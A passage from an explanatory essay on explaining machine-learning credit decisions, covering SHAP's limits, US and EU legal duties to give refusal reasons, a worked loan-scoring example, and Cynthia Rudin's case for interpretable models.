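Many explanations also do not reveal errors. If a bank's file wrongly lists six late payments, a SHAP chart will correctly show that late payments raised the applicant's risk score. The chart might prompt the loan officer to check the payment record, but she will find the mistake only if she does. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model may have used the same signals as the analysts, in which case pointing out those signals would have told the analysts little they did not already know.

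### Reducing over-reliance

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing people the model's confidence, without explaining its answers, was enough for them to outperform both the model and people working alone. The researchers also tested showing evidence for the opposite answer only when the model was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Doubting the model's answer to a hard LSAT question does not help much if the person cannot work out the right one.

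The apartment experiments support warning people about unusual cases, and perhaps asking them for their own judgement first. The second idea resembles the review procedure from DARPA's programme, in which people predicted an agent's move before they saw it. A bank could have the loan officer record her own decision before seeing the model's estimate, and could flag applicants who are unlike the people in the training data. Both changes take time or money, so the bank would need to test them against showing the estimate alone, including in some cases where the estimate is wrong.

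## Is a post-hoc explanation enough to justify a decision about a person?

In the United States and the European Union, a lender that uses a model to refuse someone credit can be legally required to explain the refusal. The rules set standards for the explanation but largely let the lender choose how to produce it from the model. SHAP is an obvious candidate because it turns a single refusal into a list of factors that the lender can rank.

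### Refusal reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender has 30 days to respond to a completed application. A refusal must come with specific reasons or with notice of the applicant's right to request them, and Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, notes that she has 60 days to make the request. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failed credit score. Regulation B calls such statements "insufficient", in a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

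Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. The lender must disclose every principal factor, even one that may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is specific enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

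For three years the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. In a press release (CFPB, 2022) and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist unless they reflected the actual ones.

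The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not rely on the documents while reviewing them. It also announced that it was reducing its own enforcement, although state authorities and other federal agencies can still act.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, so the duty to give accurate reasons remains. The bureau has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons given for refusals.

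Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado adopted rules in November 2026 that let people ask to have inaccurate data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review an adverse automated decision. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

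### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear indications that this information was incorrect.

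The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and how it reached its result, so that they can contest the decision. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex.

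An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula. The EU Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank therefore could not meet its duty by disclosing all the parameters of a neural network. But an Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

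Companies also can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart would provide only part of that explanation. If a loan officer made the final decision, the chart could not show how much weight the officer gave to the model's estimate.

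It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Lynx.legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so it appears to apply already. A lender might argue that the right depends on the postponed rules for classifying high-risk systems.

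### From SHAP scores to stated reasons

Suppose the bank in the earlier example uses a simple linear model. Each late payment adds 2 percentage points to the applicant's predicted risk, and each percentage point of her debt ratio (yearly debt payments as a share of income) adds 0.5. The model subtracts 0.25 points for each year she has had her oldest account, 0.5 for each year of her accounts' average age, and 0.2 for each $1,000 of income. Her predicted risk is 31%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%.

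The bank has to choose a comparison group before it can turn this prediction into reasons. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant with all applicants, and the other with those who only just passed. In this invented example, the average risk is 12% in the first group and 19% in the second.

| Input | Applicant | Average, all applicants | SHAP score | Average, just passed | SHAP score |
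|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, past year | 3 | 0.1 | +5.8 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Late payments, earlier | 3 | 0.4 | +5.2 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Debt ratio | 52% | 38% | +7 | 42% | +5 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 11 years | +2 | 7 years | +1 |
| Average age of accounts | 2 years | 6 years | +2 | 4 years | +1 |
| Income | $65,000 | $50,000 | −3 | $70,000 | +1 |
| Total | | | +19 | | +12 |

Next, the bank merges related inputs, because an applicant would learn little from two separate lines about late payments. When she is compared with all applicants, her debt ratio has the highest single score, but the two scores for late payments add up to 11, so late payments come first after merging. If the file had recorded late payments month by month and the bank had not merged them, they might not have appeared on the list.

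In this model, the merged score equals the score the group would get as a single player. The two can differ when inputs interact, or under conditional SHAP, as with the bank file that listed debt in two currencies. Merging can also make a reason too vague. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB warned that "purchasing history" might not be specific enough if a lender had cut someone's credit because of where she shopped.

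The last step is to rank the merged scores, drop any that lowered the risk and list no more than about four of the rest. The two comparison groups lead to different notices:

| Position | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (+11) | Debt ratio (+5) |
| 2 | Debt ratio (+7) | Late payments (+4) |
| 3 | Length of credit history (+4) | Length of credit history (+2) |
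| 4 | None | Income (+1) |

Both lists are correct, and each follows a method the commentary accepts. The applicant earns more than average but less than the people who only just passed, so income appears on only one list. If the bank used a complex model and sampled its background data, factors with close scores could also swap ranks between runs.

The commentary's methods suit points tables, in which every factor has its own points. In a points table, or any other model that adds up separate effects, the applicant's shortfall on each factor equals that factor's interventional SHAP score with the sign reversed. When factors interact, they have no points of their own, so the lender has to assign some using SHAP or another method, and defend that method's assumptions.

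Whether a SHAP explanation meets legal requirements depends partly on its value function. A lender that used conditional SHAP might list an input that the model never uses, and so break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake, but it can give a score of zero to an input that the model does use. Its list of the data used may therefore be incomplete, which matters in the EU.

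A lender's refusal notice must also cover the parts of the decision made outside the model. If the lender's system automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy, even if the model's SHAP scores point to debt. If a loan officer reviews borderline cases after the model has scored them, the reasons for a refusal must come from both stages.

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022, they found that some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a refusal, but that no tool was best in every test. This is encouraging for lenders, though a tool can identify features that matter without ranking them correctly.

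### Reasons the applicant cannot act on

An accurate notice may still give the applicant no way to get the loan. The table shows what it would take to lower her predicted risk to 20% by changing one thing at a time.

| Factor | Change needed | Can she make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Remove all six | Only if they are errors or drop off her file |
| Debt ratio | Reduce it from 52% to 30% | Yes, by cutting her yearly debt payments from $33,800 to $19,500 |
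| Length of credit history | Wait nearly 15 years | In theory |
| Income | Raise it from $65,000 to about $87,000 | Perhaps |

One of the notices lists late payments as the first reason, but the applicant cannot undo them. Each extra year of credit history would add only three-quarters of a point. That notice omits income because it counted in her favour, yet a large enough rise in income would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to her, for example that the model would have approved her with a debt ratio of 30%.

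Counterfactuals can also mislead. A search that changed only her income would find that she needed $120,000. But a higher income would also lower her ratio of debt payments to income, so she needs only about $87,000. The bank might also replace the model before she reapplies. Unless it promises to honour the old threshold, she could meet it and still be refused.

In the United States, a counterfactual alone would probably not meet the legal duty. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons for the refusal, whether or not she can change them, and a notice that mentioned only her debt ratio would leave out one of those reasons, her late payments. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet judgment leaves more room for counterfactuals, although the national court still has to decide whether one is sufficient.

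The applicant may simply want to know whether the bank made a mistake. If she checks her records and finds that one of the six late payments was an error, her predicted risk falls from 31% to 29%, and the bank would still refuse her. She can work this out only because the model is simple enough to write down:

risk = 7.75 + 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 52 − 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 65 = 31

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

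The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people facing serious decisions should be able to get a formula like this one. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that post-hoc explanations are the wrong remedy for models that nobody can interpret.

Her main argument is that if an explanation always matched the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and the original would be unnecessary. If it does not always match, it is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

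This is a serious problem for methods that imitate a complex model, such as LIME. It applies less directly to SHAP, whose scores are not predictions of what the model would do in other cases. An exact SHAP score is a correct summary, but it omits information that matters when someone wants to challenge a decision. With only the scores, the applicant could not have worked out how much one wrongly recorded late payment had counted against her.

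Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error on their form, and those defendants could not easily tell whether an error had affected their score.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that a computer learned from Florida court records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. She reports that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

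A defendant could check every fact these rules use. He could also see that they treat young men more harshly than young women and object to that, which would be much harder with a secret formula. However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Vidal and Ferry cite research from 2018 in which such tools were no more accurate or fair than people with no expertise. The comparison shows that courts gained little from the complexity of COMPAS, but it does not show that three rules are as good as any possible model.

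An interpretable model also does not determine which reasons a refusal letter should list. The bank's formula has only six inputs, but it still produced two different lists, depending on the comparison group. With such a model, though, the applicant can recalculate the prediction herself and test the effect of any change.

### How much accuracy does a simple model cost?

Rudin's proposal would be hard to accept if interpretable models made many more mistakes. With a less accurate credit model, a lender refuses more people who would have repaid and approves more who will default, and a clear explanation of the error helps neither group.

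For data in tables, interpretable models often seem to lose little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of generalised additive model, which add up a separate curve for each feature, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Microsoft researchers had reported a similar result in 2019 for one generalised additive model on US census data. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.928 at predicting who had a high income, compared with 0.927 for a leading method that combines many decision trees and 0.907 for logistic regression.

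These results are good evidence that an opaque model isn't necessarily better, but they don't show that a simple one will do as well on every bank's data. Some additive models include curves for pairs of features, which improve accuracy but make the model harder to read. Even a small difference in accuracy can matter to a lender with millions of customers.

Such results can be expected because, according to Vidal and Ferry, many models can often predict almost equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this pattern the Rashomon effect. If many models are about equally accurate, one of them may well be simple, and the bank can then choose it with little loss of accuracy.

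The same effect raises a problem for refusal reasons. With two equally accurate models, a bank might refuse the same applicant because of her debts under one and because of her short credit history under the other. Each notice would be faithful to its model. But the applicant might fairly ask why the bank chose that model, and she could not learn this from SHAP or a readable formula.

Finding a good simple model can be harder than training a complex one. With 100 possible features, there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and choosing the best small subset for a linear model is NP-hard. But programs that solve such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. Vidal and Ferry describe one from 2026 that can handle problems with up to 100,000 features. So if a bank tries a quick logistic regression and finds it inaccurate,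 it has not shown that its problem needs an opaque model.

In their 2021 review, Gunning and his colleagues reported that explainability can improve performance, although DARPA's programme had assumed a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance, which can help it learn better representations of the world.

Their finding weakens the assumed trade-off but only partly supports Rudin. It concerns systems trained to explain themselves, and many of these were deep neural networks that nobody could read in full. It also gives no reason to expect SHAP to improve predictions, because SHAP leaves the model unchanged.

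### Where interpretable models fall short

The evidence for simple models comes mostly from tabular data, where each column already means something to people. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and a short list of rules about pixels could not recognise a tumour. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so a bird's head might count as evidence for a species because it resembles a particular example. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and the user can see that two patches match without knowing whether colour, shape or texture made the difference. No simple model can do what a large language model does with long documents and open-ended text.

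A bank may avoid some of these difficulties by not using such models to make the final decision. For instance, it could use a language model to extract an applicant's income from her payslips, then enter the figure into a points table. She could check the figure and the calculation, but not how the language model read the payslips.

Even a model made of simple parts can be too large to read. An additive model with 600 features has 600 curves, and a loan officer will not read them all. She might look only at the features that contributed most to one prediction. In an additive model, these contributions are the same as the interventional SHAP scores. The scores describe the model exactly, but if she reads only a few of them, she is again relying on a summary. As the experiments on apartment prices showed, people may miss a model's mistakes even when they can see its formula and it has only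 two features.

Post-hoc methods are also useful for finding faults before a model affects anyone. An explanation that points to a leaked patient ID or a hospital tag doesn't have to be right every time, because developers can directly test whether the model relies on it.

Auditors can compare explanations across groups in a similar way. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the group's overall results look fair. To detect this, the auditor calculates Shapley values for many people and trains a second model to predict each person's group from those values alone. If it does better than chance, the features' contributions differ between groups.

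The test can reveal a pattern that approval rates would not show, but it does not show whether the pattern is justified. If men in the data earn more than women, the scores for income will differ by sex even in a model that treats every dollar the same. Ferrara counts such indirect differences as unequal treatment, while a lender might call income a legitimate factor. An auditor would have to investigate further before accusing the bank of discrimination, and a refused applicant would still need to know why the model rejected her application.
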